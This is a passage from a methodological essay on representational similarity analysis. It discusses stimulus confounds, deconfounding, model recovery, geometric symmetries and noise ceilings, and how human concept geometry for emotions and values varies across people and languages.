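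Two systems can also produce the same geometry from the same inputs while differing internally. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) reports that standard similarity measures do not detect even fundamental changes in how a network's units are organised by their responses, and that a small, unrepresentative subset of units can be enough to produce similar results. This problem is separate from the mimic effect, and better test items would not necessarily solve it.

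### Items that separate the explanations

The critics and RSA's developers agree on the most practical remedy, which is to choose items for which rival explanations make different predictions. Dujmović and colleagues recommend "controversial stimuli", a method by Tal Golan and others that selects such items for competing models. In the example of the shiny and round objects, a toaster would work because it is shiny but not round.

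The two camps have come closest to a direct exchange over a broader critique by Bowers's group, which argued that image networks explain few findings about human vision. Golan and colleagues, including Kriegeskorte, replied that such networks are a language for expressing hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis. Researchers could therefore build one network that relies on texture and another that relies on shape, and see which fits the brain better. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues responded in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* that this reply fails to address their concerns. They maintain that networks predict brain activity well only in studies that make no attempt to rule out confounds.

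I'll take the emotion case, because it shows what the remedy can do.

 

Suppose a researcher tests joy, pride, grief and fear. In the original stories, the two pleasant emotions occur at weddings and the two unpleasant ones occur in hospitals. In the crossed stories, joy and grief occur at weddings, and pride and fear occur in hospitals. In the table, 1 means that the emotions in a pair differ, and 0 means that they do not.

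| Pair | Valence | Setting, original stories | Setting, crossed stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| joy and pride | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| joy and grief | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| joy and fear | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| pride and grief | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| pride and fear | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| grief and fear | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the original stories, valence and setting predict identical matrices, so the correlation between the matrices is 1 and no score could distinguish a model that tracks valence from one that tracks settings. With the crossed stories, the correlation is −0.5, and a model that tracks settings would fit the human data badly. Alternatively, the researcher could use both settings equally often for every emotion, so that the effect of setting cancels out when the vectors are averaged.

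Researchers can control only for features that someone has thought of. Malhotra and Bowers removed the influence of the background, but they warn that the remaining accuracy could come from another confound, such as the texture of the objects. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) reports that texture is the main thing that networks and the human visual system share. Some features are also hard to separate from the concept itself. For example, a researcher can set a story about grief at a wedding, but can hardly remove all loss from the story and keep it about grief.

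Dujmović and colleagues also suggest combining RSA with other methods, such as linear prediction. But a confound in the items can affect every method, and the background experiment shows that it can affect linear prediction. Ramirez (2026), in *Why "Convergent Evidence" and "Representational Similarity Analysis" Fail as Methodological Principles*, objects that vision scientists often treat agreement across methods as a principle when it is only a rule of thumb.

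### Subtracting a known confound

When researchers can't change the items, they can try to remove a confound statistically. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, do this for the similarity of the inputs themselves. Two pictures with similar pixels tend to produce similar activity in the early layers of almost any network, even one with random weights. The researchers therefore compute a matrix K₀ from the raw inputs and subtract as much of it as possible from each network's matrix K:

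K′ = K − αK₀

Here α is the value that minimizes the remainder K′ in the least-squares sense. They then compare the two remainders as usual, with RSA or CKA.

In a demonstration with 20 pictures, the first layers of two randomised networks had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a version of it trained further on similar pictures. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72, which is the expected order.

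Corrected RSA did less well in a larger test by Cui and colleagues, who compared one trained network with 50 others trained on different pictures. For each of the network's eight blocks of layers, they counted how many of the 50 pairs a measure identified as clearly more similar than pairs of random networks, which they made in two ways. In the first two blocks, corrected RSA identified every pair, while ordinary RSA identified between 0 and 88 per cent. Corrected RSA identified at most 8 per cent in the third block and none in the remaining five. Corrected CKA worked in the first four blocks. The deeper layers may really differ from one trained network to another, so the low rates there don't prove that the correction failed. But they give little reason to rely on it for abstract concepts, which researchers often look for in deeper layers.

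For emotion stories, the counterpart of K₀ would be a matrix of how similar the stories' words are, as in a lexical baseline. Subtracting it would remove only what word overlap captures. Similarly, subtracting pixel similarity would hardly affect the single-pixel confound, because one pixel barely changes the overall similarity of two photographs. Dujmović and colleagues say they know of no statistical method that can fully remove confounds the researcher has not identified. The shuffling correction that Gröger and colleagues use does not help either, because shuffling the labels breaks the link between the items and the confound, so the confound raises the real score but not the shuffled ones.

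Even a known confound can survive if the researcher measures it imperfectly. Suppose a confound correlates at 0.9 with both the human and the model matrix and is the only thing they share, so that the two matrices correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the researcher's measure of the confound correlates at only 0.8 with the real one, it correlates at 0.72 with each matrix. The standard formula for a correlation with a third variable held constant then gives

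(0.81 − 0.72²) / (1 − 0.72²) ≈ 0.61

The corrected score should be zero, but it is still high enough to look like a real match.

Statistical correction works better when the study design already separates the rival explanations. In brain imaging, *Dorsolateral prefrontal activity supports a cognitive space organization of cognitive control* tested whether similar kinds of mental conflict produce similar brain activity, but the kind of conflict was tied to where the stimuli appeared on the screen. The researchers varied the locations between participants, then used a regression model on the similarities across participants to estimate the two effects separately. With emotion stories, a researcher could vary the settings between sets of stories and include both valence and setting in the model. If valence and setting always varied together, no regression could separate their effects.

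## Whether a good fit can identify the right explanation

Even when rival explanations predict different results, an analysis can pick the wrong one. Model recovery measures how often this happens by running the analysis on data simulated from a known explanation. In tests with vision models, the wrong model often fits best. An analysis can also miss a real similarity, because two systems that do exactly the same job can have very different geometries.

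### Simulating 20 candidate models

In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) ran a large recovery test on 20 vision models. They used 4.5 million human judgments about photographs of 1,854 objects. For each judgment, a person picked the odd one out of three photographs.

To predict these choices, the researchers took a model's activity vector for each photograph and multiplied it by a matrix of weights, W. The similarity S of two photographs was the dot product of their transformed vectors. A person should pick photograph a when b and c look most alike, so a gets the score

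q(a) = exp(S(b,c)/T)

Photographs b and c get their scores in the same way, each from the similarity of the other two. The predicted probability of picking a is its share of the total:

P(a) = q(a) / [q(a) + q(b) + q(c)]

T sets how random the choices are. For example, if S is 2 for b and c, 1 for a and b, and 0 for a and c, then with T = 1 the model picks a 67 per cent of the time. People are about as unpredictable. When roughly 30 people judged the same trials, the majority choice of the others matched a person's answer 67.8 per cent of the time. Avitan and Golan set T for each model so that its simulated choices were equally variable.

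The recovery test had four steps:

1. Fit W for each of the 20 models to the human judgments.
2. Choose one fitted model as the source and simulate choices from it on new trials.
3. Fit all 20 models, including the source, to the simulated choices from scratch.
4. Check whether the source best predicts simulated choices about photographs that the fitting did not use.

The researchers ran 600 simulations for each of 18 amounts of data. With a few thousand training trials, the analysis identified the source less than 20 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. The rate was still below 50 per cent at 100,000 trials and below 80 per cent at 4.2 million.

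Ordinary overfitting can't explain these failures, since step 4 uses new photographs. The number of weights can't explain them either, because recovery did not improve when Avitan and Golan reduced every model to 500 dimensions. Before that reduction, the models' final layers have between 512 and 4,096 units, so W has between about 260,000 and 16.8 million entries, and the largest matrices might fit best regardless of the source.

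Broader questions were also hard to answer. In a larger set of 30 models, the researchers asked only whether the best-fitting model had the same kind of training as the source: classifying images, matching images to text, or learning from images without labels. Even with 4.2 million trials, the two matched only 73.7 per cent of the time. They matched on type of architecture, convolutional network or transformer, 70.3 per cent of the time.

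### Why the wrong model wins

The errors followed a pattern in which OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, a model trained to match images with captions, often ranked first on data generated by other models. Removing it would not have solved the problem, because four of the 20 models had an average rank worse than second on data they had generated themselves.

Avitan and Golan looked for causes by comparing each model's distance matrix before and after fitting to the human data. Before fitting, correlations between different models' matrices were typically between 0.2 and 0.5. Fitting moved all the matrices towards the human arrangement, and so towards one another. The models whose matrices moved furthest were the hardest to identify as the source of simulated choices, because those choices reflected the fitted weights more than the original representation. These models were also less likely to give the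 best fit to other models' data.

The other significant predictor was effective dimensionality, which measures how many dimensions carry a meaningful share of the variation:

ED = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along dimension i. If the variance is spread evenly over 50 dimensions, ED is 50, and if one dimension has nearly all of it, ED is close to 1. The analysis was less likely to identify sources with a high ED after fitting. CLIP ResNet-50 had the lowest ED of the 20 models, 16, and its geometry moved least. EfficientNet B7, which the analysis often failed to identify, had the highest ED, 218. With only 20 models, these associations are suggestive and the size of each effect is uncertain.

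Step 1 had already made the sources resemble one another, which arguably made the test unfairly hard. But researchers face the same situation with real data, because the models they most want to tell apart are the ones that fit people well.

### What fitting adds and removes

The table gives the percentage of human choices that four of the models predicted correctly, with three amounts of fitting. Guessing would score 33.3 per cent.

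| Model | No fitting | One weight per unit | Full matrix W |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 47.8 | 55.8 | 59.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 53.7 | 55.6 | 59.3 |
| NASNet Large | 38.0 | 43.4 | 51.1 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 36.9 | 39.9 | 50.7 |

ViT-L/16 beats CLIP ResNet-50 by 5.9 percentage points without fitting but trails it by 0.3 with the full matrix. Across all 20 models, the gap between best and worst shrinks from 16.8 points to 8.9. Avitan and Golan repeated the recovery test at each level of fitting and found that more flexible fitting predicts people better but makes it harder to tell which model is the source, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would always choose the most flexible fit.

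Fitting a model's geometry to human data removes information about how the two differed. Suppose people place happy, calm, angry and sad at valence ±2 and arousal ±1, as before, while a model places them at valence ±1 and arousal ±2. The squared distances in the two systems correlate at −0.04. If a researcher reweights the model's two dimensions, the best fit doubles valence and halves arousal, and the correlation becomes 1.

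There is a good argument for fitting a network's features to human data. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) points out that a network may have "the right features in the wrong proportions". A researcher who wants to know whether a network has learned the features that a brain region uses may not care about the proportions. But the claim that a model arranges emotions as people do is about proportions, and fitting takes those from the human data rather than from the model.

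Storrs and colleagues measured the effect on real brain recordings. They compared nine image networks, with 8 to 201 layers, to functional MRI data from 24 people who viewed 62 pictures, using a region of the visual cortex that responds to objects. They reduced each layer to 100 principal components, the directions along which its responses to a separate set of photographs varied most. They then weighted the components, and then the layers, to match the brain's distance matrix, and tested the result on new people and new pictures.

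Weighting the components raised the variance that the trained networks accounted for, on average, from 21 to 48 per cent of what any model could explain. Before weighting, 8 of the 36 pairs of networks differed by more than people's brains differ from one another, but none did afterwards. The researchers suggest that the networks may share whatever matters for predicting this brain region. A less favourable possibility, based on Avitan and Golan's simulations, is that flexible fitting hides real differences. The brain data alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct, because nobody knows which network, if any, is right.

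### An earlier test without noise

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested whether standard methods would identify the right model under nearly ideal conditions. They replaced the brain with an artificial network of known architecture and compared it with six candidate models. One candidate had the same architecture as this target, but in nearly every case it had different random starting weights. The target's responses had no noise, and the researchers could record 3,000 of its units at once.

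Linear regression, which fits weights to predict each unit, identified the right architecture for most layers. But for some layers of ResNet18, a network that passes information only forwards, the best match was CORnet-S, which has feedback connections. A neuroscientist who got the same result for a brain region might conclude that the region relies on feedback.

Linear CKA, the unfitted measure closely related to RSA, ranked the right architecture first every time, although some wrong ones came close. It did less well when the exact architecture was not among the candidates. Han and colleagues then compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets to see only which family matched better. For seven layers of one convolutional target and seven layers of the transformer target, CKA scores did not differ significantly between the families.

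This second test is closer to research on brains and people, where the candidates almost never include the true explanation. Avitan and Golan likewise say of their own simulations that a method is unreliable if it can't find the right model among the candidates, but that even a method that passes this test may mislead when the right model is missing.

### Four neurons on a ring

In all these cases, different systems looked alike. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that the reverse can also happen, using four neurons that encode a direction on a circle, such as the direction of a moving object. Their preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, starting at an angle φ. Each neuron's activity is the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the one shown, or zero if that cosine is negative.

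Changing φ rotates all four preferred directions together. The table shows the activity of the four neurons for two values of φ.

| Direction shown | Activity when φ = 0° | Activity when φ = 45° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) |
| 90° | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |
| 180° | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| 270° | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) |

Both versions encode the direction perfectly. The first and third neurons prefer opposite directions, so subtracting the third's activity from the first's gives the position along one axis. Subtracting the fourth's from the second's gives the position along the perpendicular axis. Together, the two positions determine the direction for any φ, as long as the value of φ is available to the next stage.

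The similarities, however, depend on φ. When φ is 0°, neighbouring directions in the table activate different neurons, so the dot product of their vectors is 0. When φ is 45°, neighbours share an active neuron and the dot product is 0.5. For any φ between 0° and 90°, it is

similarity of neighbours = sin φ cos φ

while the similarity of opposite directions stays at 0. At φ = 0°, then, 90° is as far from 0° as 180° is, and the distances contain no trace of the circle.

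How much this affects a similarity score depends on the measure and the items. The CKA between the two versions is 0.82. The Pearson correlation of their distances is undefined because all six distances at φ = 0° are equal. If φ is strictly between 0° and 90° in both systems, the correlation for these four directions is exactly 1, even if the two angles differ. With eight evenly spaced directions, the correlation between the versions at 0° and 45° is 0.66. Someone who saw only that score might conclude that the two systems encode direction in importantly different ways.

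### When equal matrices mean equal codes

The cut-off at zero causes the discrepancy. If neurons could have negative activity, rotating their preferred directions would leave every dot product unchanged. With the cut-off, rotating the preferred directions is not the same as rotating the activity vectors.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that this distinction decides the matter. Let h(x) and g(x) be the activity vectors of two systems with the same number of units for stimulus x. Their dot-product matrices are equal for all possible stimuli if and only if there is a single matrix O, a rotation or reflection, such that

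g(x) = O h(x) for every x

One half of the proof is easy, since rotations and reflections never change dot products. For the other half, choose a few stimuli whose vectors h(x) are enough to build all the others as weighted sums. The same stimuli have the same dot products in the second system, and a standard theorem then supplies a matrix O that maps one set of vectors onto the other. For any further stimulus,

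|g(x) − O h(x)|² = |g(x)|² − 2 g(x) · O h(x) + |h(x)|²

Writing h(x) as a weighted sum of the chosen vectors shows that the middle dot product equals |h(x)|². The other two terms also equal |h(x)|², so the total is zero and the two vectors are equal. The same result holds for matrices of Euclidean distances, except that the systems may also differ by a constant shift.

A perfect match would therefore be very informative, because a weighted sum could extract the same information from either system once its weights were suitably rotated. But the theorem requires the matrices to be equal for every possible stimulus, so equality on 45 emotions would establish a rotation for those 45 only. A correlation of 1 is also a weaker condition than equality, as the ring with four directions shows, and a correlation of 0.8 does not guarantee that a rotation relates the two systems.

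### How far the symmetry argument reaches

The ring works because the task treats all directions alike. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that rotating the preferred directions never affects performance on such a task, even with noisy neurons. If the task makes some directions more important than others, the angle φ can affect performance.

For this reason, the argument probably doesn't apply to emotions or values. Psychologists arrange both in circles, but rotating the circle of emotions would put anger where joy was, and people respond very differently to the two. On Schwartz's circle of values, a one-step rotation would replace power with security.

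The effect also shrinks as neurons are added. With n neurons, where n is a multiple of four, the largest change in similarity (as a cosine) between neighbouring directions is

(2/n) tan(π/n)

which is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.0006 for a hundred. However, this assumes that each neuron responds to half of the circle. Neurons that respond to narrower ranges bring the effect back, and so can training. In one simulation, 15 neurons gradually lined up along only four directions.

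The researchers also trained 1,000 small networks to compress and reconstruct a handwritten character at different rotations. The further apart two networks' angles φ were, the lower the CKA between them (correlation −0.91). The angle had no clear relation to how well the networks reconstructed the character. For large image models trained on ordinary photographs, the researchers show only that similarity scores can depend on rotation. They don't claim that the rotated versions would work equally well.

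### The same function from different geometries

A more general argument needs no symmetry. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study networks with two layers of weights and no cut-off at zero. The first matrix, W₁, turns the input x into an internal representation, and the second, W₂, turns the representation into the output. For any invertible matrix Q,

W₂ W₁ x = (W₂ Q⁻¹)(Q W₁) x

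The output is the same on both sides, but the internal representation changes from W₁x to QW₁x. Unless Q is a rotation or reflection, the distances between representations generally change too.

The emotion example illustrates this. The two systems whose distances correlate at −0.04 differ only in that one has twice the valence and half the arousal of the other. If the next stage weights the two dimensions to compensate, the two systems produce the same outputs.

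Braun and colleagues showed that a network can give the same answers with very different internal representations. They took a network that had learned where items belong in a hierarchy and rearranged its representations of the items into the outline of an elephant without changing its answers. They did something similar with a network that recognises handwritten digits and, unlike the first, has a cut-off at zero. The representations of 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, and the network still assigned every training image to the same digit as before.

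Conversely, two networks may differ only in the second matrix. Two language models could therefore arrange the emotions identically, yet one could respond to a frightened user with comfort and the other with mockery.

Why, then, do networks that learn the same task so often resemble one another? Braun and colleagues looked for a property that would rule out the arbitrary arrangements. Good performance on new data does not, and neither does robustness to noisy inputs. Robustness to small random changes in the weights does. Up to constants, the expected error under such changes is

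(size of the internal activity)² + (size of the second matrix)²

so the most robust networks keep both small, and they all have the same similarity matrix. Training methods that favour small weights may push networks in a similar direction. Elephants are therefore possible without being likely, and a match between two trained networks may reflect a shared pressure towards economical solutions. Even so, networks that minimise the size of both weight matrices have a different similarity matrix from those that minimise internal activity and the second matrix, although each matrix is unique and both kinds of network perform the task perfectly.

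A related result covers language models directly. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) consider models that compute the probability of the next token y after a text x as

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

f(x) is the model's final vector for the text, and g(y) is a vector for the token. Multiplying every f(x) by an invertible matrix A, and every g(y) by the inverse of A's transpose, leaves the dot products unchanged, and so all the probabilities too. Under a mild condition that large vocabularies easily meet, two models with identical probabilities are provably related in this way, up to a constant shift in the token vectors. Models that behave identically can therefore still differ by stretching and shearing in their final geometry, which can change the distances between concepts.

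Nearly identical probabilities guarantee even less about whether two models' representations match. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models whose probabilities are arbitrarily close but whose representations are not related by any linear transformation. Both models assign so much probability to the most likely token that the arrangement of the other tokens hardly affects the probabilities. They found a similar effect in image classifiers that performed about equally well. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks tended to have more similar representations, so greater width may reduce the problem in practice.

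### What carries over to language models

A similarity score, high or low, does not prove whether two systems work the same way. A low score can still be evidence against the claim that a model arranges concepts as people do, since that claim is about geometry. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model can use the concepts in the same way.

The recovery rates from vision research don't transfer directly to concept geometry. They come from fits with hundreds of thousands or millions of weights, while many comparisons of concept geometry correlate a language model's matrix with a human one without fitting any weights. Han and colleagues' result for CKA is a closer precedent because it also involved no fitting. It is fairly encouraging, since the right architecture ranked first whenever it was a candidate. But that ranking required several candidates, so it can't be done in a study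 that reports only one model's correlation with one human matrix.

Choosing a layer or a component is a mild form of fitting. Keeping only one principal component is the same as using a matrix W that multiplies that component by 1 and all the others by 0. Such choices can affect scores considerably. Storrs and colleagues found that reducing each layer to its top 100 components, all weighted equally, raised the average correlation with the brain by 25.5 per cent. This was legitimate because they made the choice in advance, without using brain data. Trying many numbers of components and reporting the best result would have been fitting.

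The inflation from picking the best of M scores grows slowly. Gröger and colleagues show that, when there is no real similarity, the expected best score is at most

μ + Cσ √(log M)

where μ is the average chance score, σ measures how much chance scores vary and C is a constant. Going from 10 options to 1,000 raises the square root by a factor of only 1.7. But the starting point can already be substantial in a small sample. Suppose a researcher correlates ten components from each of 60 layers with people's valence ratings for 45 emotions. If the 600 components were independent and unrelated to valence, the best one would typically correlate at about 0.47, ignoring the sign, compared with about 0.10 for a single component. Real layers overlap, so the true figure would be lower.

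A permutation test that includes the search corrects for this. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies one to pairs of models, searching over every pair of layers. It sets every score at or below the level expected from chance to zero and rescales the rest so that a perfect match still scores 1. A study of emotions or values could apply the same test to its choice of layers and components. The mimic effect would remain, as it does after any such shuffling.

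Researchers could also run a recovery test on the explanations themselves. They could simulate noisy human data from valence alone, from valence and arousal, and from story settings, and see how often their analysis picks the right source. For two explanations, a simple formula gives a rough idea. Suppose their distance matrices correlate at ρ, and the data correlate at r with the true one. If the errors are independent across m pairs of items, the chance of picking the true explanation is

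Φ( r √(m(1 − ρ)/2) / √(1 − r²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. Take ρ = 0.97, the correlation between valence alone and valence with arousal in the four-emotion example, and r = 0.5. Ten emotions make 45 pairs, and the analysis would be right 68 per cent of the time, when guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. With 45 emotions and 990 pairs, the figure rises to 99 per cent. Both are optimistic, because pairs that share an emotion also share its errors. When two explanations predict identical matrices, as valence and setting did in the uncrossed stories about weddings and hospitals, ρ is 1 and the rate stays at 50 per cent however many emotions the researchers add.

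## What the human side of the comparison consists of

Researchers estimate the human matrix from people's answers, which vary with the question, the person and the language. A model can match a single human geometry only to the extent that people share one.

### Ratings, arrangements and odd ones out

The simplest method is to ask people how similar two things are. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023), ten people rated all 435 pairs of 30 things on a seven-point scale. Rating every pair takes too long for longer lists, so researchers often ask people to arrange many items at once. The data used in *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (Chong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came from eight people, who each had 45 minutes to arrange 100 images inside a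 circle, with similar images close together.

The odd-one-out task needs no rating scale, but covering every triplet of the 1,854 objects in *THINGS-data* would take 1.06 billion judgments. The researchers collected 4.7 million and fitted a 66-dimension model to predict the rest, so the full human similarity matrix is largely the model's output.

Suresh and colleagues tested whether different methods of measuring human concepts give the same geometry. They compared their ratings with a task in which Americans chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, and with lists of features that Dutch-speaking Belgians had produced years earlier. Distances from one method accounted for 72 to 96 per cent of the variation in distances from another. The researchers conclude that human concepts are robust to task, language and culture. However, the 30 things they tested were 15 tools and 15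 reptiles and amphibians. The ratings and word choices separated these two groups strongly and showed little structure within them, so the division between the groups could account for much of the agreement.

The instructions people receive can change which objects they judge to be similar. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* (Kim, Quek and colleagues, 2026), 695 students judged triplets drawn from 190 objects. Some students chose the two objects that looked most alike, others the two with the most similar function, and others the two they would most likely find together. Given a parrot, a chick and a tractor, the last group was expected to pair the chick with the tractor because both belong on a farm. Each instruction produced a different matrix, but pictures and words produced similar matrices when the instruction was the same.

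Without such instructions, people choose their own criterion. In *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, nearly all pairs of participants had significantly correlated matrices, but one person sorted the objects by shape instead of category. Someone who compares fear and anger could likewise judge them by how unpleasant they are or by what people do when they feel them.

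### Calculating a noise ceiling

*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* defines the noise ceiling as the expected score of the true model, given the noise in the data. Nobody knows the true model, so researchers estimate the ceiling from how well people's responses predict one another. In an invented example, five people pick the odd one out in each of two triplets.

| Triplet | Votes | Predicting the most common answer | Predicting each person from the other four |
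|---|---|---|---|
| joy, pride, grief | grief 4, joy 1 | 80% | 80% |
| fear, anger, sadness | sadness 3, anger 2 | 60% | 30% |
| Average | | 70% | 55% |

The figure is 30 per cent because leaving out someone who chose sadness produces a tie between the other four, which counts as half a correct prediction, while leaving out someone who chose anger produces a wrong prediction. The 70 per cent is too high, since each person's answer is among those used to predict it, and the 55 per cent is too low, since four people are a poor guide to general opinion. The true ceiling should lie between the two, and the gap shrinks as more people take part.

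Avitan and Golan set how random their simulated choices were using a leave-one-out ceiling of this kind, 67.8 per cent agreement. Their best model scored 59.6 per cent, which is 88 per cent of that ceiling but only 76 per cent of the way from guessing to the ceiling.

The same reasoning applies to matrices. Suppose any two people's matrices correlate at c because they share one common arrangement and differ at random otherwise. The common arrangement then correlates with each person's matrix at √c. With n people, the two estimates are

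lower = c / √(c + (1 − c)/(n − 1))

upper = √(c + (1 − c)/n)

For ten people and c = 0.36, the true ceiling is 0.60, and the lower and upper estimates are 0.55 and 0.65. If people share nothing, c is 0, but the upper estimate is still 1/√n. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) gives this figure as 0.128 for its 61 participants.

A model's score also depends on whether researchers compare it with individuals or with their average. Averaging cancels much of the individual variation, so in the same example a model that perfectly captured the arrangement people share would score 0.60 against individuals and 0.92 against the average of the ten matrices.

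A model that reaches the ceiling can still be wrong. Schütt and colleagues say that such a model cannot be statistically rejected, and that finding its remaining faults would require more data.

### Disagreement that is not noise

The noise ceiling treats all disagreement between people as noise, but much of it comes from stable differences between them. In the object data, people who saw the same triplet twice gave the same answer about 86 per cent of the time, while other people's answers predicted theirs only about 68 per cent of the time. The repeat came only 16 to 20 trials later, so memory may have raised the 86 per cent figure. Even so, a model at the ceiling could miss much of how any one person sees the objects.

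*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) estimated how many versions of a common concept people hold. The researchers asked 1,799 Americans about ten animals or ten politicians. Each participant had one target, such as a finch, and answered 36 questions of the form "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Participants answered each question twice and gave the same answer 88 per cent of the time. The researchers then grouped people with similar answers, using a statistical method that allows for this inconsistency and favours fewer groups.

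One study, with about 100 people per concept, found 5 to 13 groups of people with different versions of each animal concept, and 9 to 19 for each politician. It estimated that at least ten to thirty versions of a concept exist in the population, even for common nouns. The chance that two random people shared a version was 14 to 70 per cent for animals and 13 to 33 per cent for politicians. Participants were mostly unaware of these differences, and tended to expect about two thirds of others to agree with them whatever the true share.

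The number of groups doesn't show how much they differ. Two people who reliably differ on a few of the 36 questions could be placed in different groups and still have similar geometries. Marti and colleagues also report 50 per cent agreement between people, and as little as 33 per cent for some concepts, but these figures can't be the simple share of matching answers, because if a fraction p of people choose one of two options, two random people match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half.

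### What averaging hides

An average can have a structure that no participant has. Suppose half of the people in a study judge emotions only by valence and the other half only by arousal. The squared distances would be:

| Pair | Valence only | Arousal only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| happy and calm | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| angry and sad | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| happy and angry | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| calm and sad | 4 | 0 | 2 |
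| happy and sad | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| calm and angry | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The average column exactly matches what the two-dimensional theory of emotion predicts when both dimensions count equally. A model with that geometry would have a correlation of 1 with the average but 0.5 with each participant.

Chong and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in real data. They adjusted models that predict a person's brain activity so that the models also reflected similarity judgments. Adjusting them towards a population-level measure of similarity improved the match with individuals' judgments, but only the models adjusted towards each person's own judgments reproduced which participants made similar judgments. The study had only eight participants.

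People's judgments can also run against the average. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, analysed ten public datasets with about 20,000 people, most of whom had rated how much they liked something. Among 2,501 people who rated the attractiveness of faces, 1.6 per cent had preferences that ran against the average overall. Among 553 who rated artworks, 9.6 per cent did, and 28 per cent ran against it on the main dimension, from abstract to figurative. The 28 per cent figure depends on who takes part, since the share was much smaller in another group who rated the same artworks.

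A distance matrix can't show that two people order the same items in opposite directions along a dimension, because reversing a dimension leaves all distances the same. For example, someone who loves abstract art and someone who hates it may place an abstract painting equally far from a portrait.

### Emotion words in 2,474 languages

Most of the evidence so far concerns objects and images. For emotions, *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019) makes the broadest comparison. It looked for words that cover more than one concept, which often happens when speakers see the concepts as similar. Persian, for example, has one word for both grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa has one word for both grief and anxiety.

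The researchers collected cases where one word covers more than one concept, for 24 emotion concepts in 2,474 languages. For each of 20 language families, they built a network linking concepts that share a word and divided it into clusters. They then measured how well the clusters of different families agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The average was 0.09 for emotions and 0.35 for colours. Sparse networks can lower these figures artificially, but in a stricter comparison that left out the weakest cases, the figures were 0.22 for emotions and 0.41 for colours. Anxiety was close to fear in Tai-Kadai languages and closer to grief and regret in Austroasiatic ones. Families that were geographically closer tended to have more similar clusters.

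Jackson and colleagues nonetheless found a common pattern in the clusters. They asked 200 online participants to rate the concepts on six dimensions and tested which ratings best predicted the clusters. Valence was the best predictor in 13 of the 19 families they could analyse, and arousal in the other six. Dominance, certainty, sociability and the tendency to approach or avoid were much weaker predictors.

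The coarsest part of emotion geometry is therefore the most likely to be universal. If a model matches English speakers on valence, it probably matches speakers of many other languages to some degree. But a match on whether anxiety is closer to fear or to grief may hold for only some languages.

### Three accounts of emotion

Psychologists also disagree about what emotions are, and their theories imply different matrices. The categorical account, which draws on Darwin, holds that a few basic emotions, such as anger, fear and sadness, evolved in mammalian brains and that other emotions derive from them. The dimensional account describes every emotion by its position on a few scales, usually valence and arousal. Constructionists hold that people make emotions out of basic bodily signals, using concepts learned from their culture.

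Anger and fear are close together in valence and arousal, but they count as distinct kinds in a categorical theory. A constructionist would expect the distance between them to vary between cultures and perhaps between situations. The accounts overlap, since constructionists usually accept valence and arousal as the biological part of emotion.

Jackson and colleagues think the link with geography favours constructionism, but they acknowledge that other theories also allow for cultural variation. Their evidence concerns word meanings, and people could have the same feelings while dividing them up differently in language.

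Brain scans have not settled whether each basic emotion has its own circuit. If each did, researchers might expect to find a pattern of activity that appears whenever someone is afraid but not when they are angry. Such patterns have been hard to establish. A computer can learn to distinguish emotions using brain activity, but it may do so by combining many weak tendencies, none of which is present every time. Researchers therefore have no agreed brain geometry of emotion to compare with a model's, and most comparisons rely on people's ratings of words or situations.

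### How well survey data fit the Schwartz circle

The Schwartz circle is instead based on many people's ratings of how important each value is to them. Researchers place two values close together if the same people tend to rate both highly. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* explains that values closer around the circle are more positively correlated. Achievement and power are neighbours because people who care about one tend to care about the other, whether or not they judge the two similar in meaning. Calculating such a correlation requires ratings from a group of people, whereas the distance between two concept vectors can be measured within a single model.

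To draw the circle, researchers use multidimensional scaling, which places the values on a flat map so that the distances reflect the correlations as closely as possible. A common measure of the error is

Stress-1 = √[ Σ (d − d̂)² / Σ d² ]

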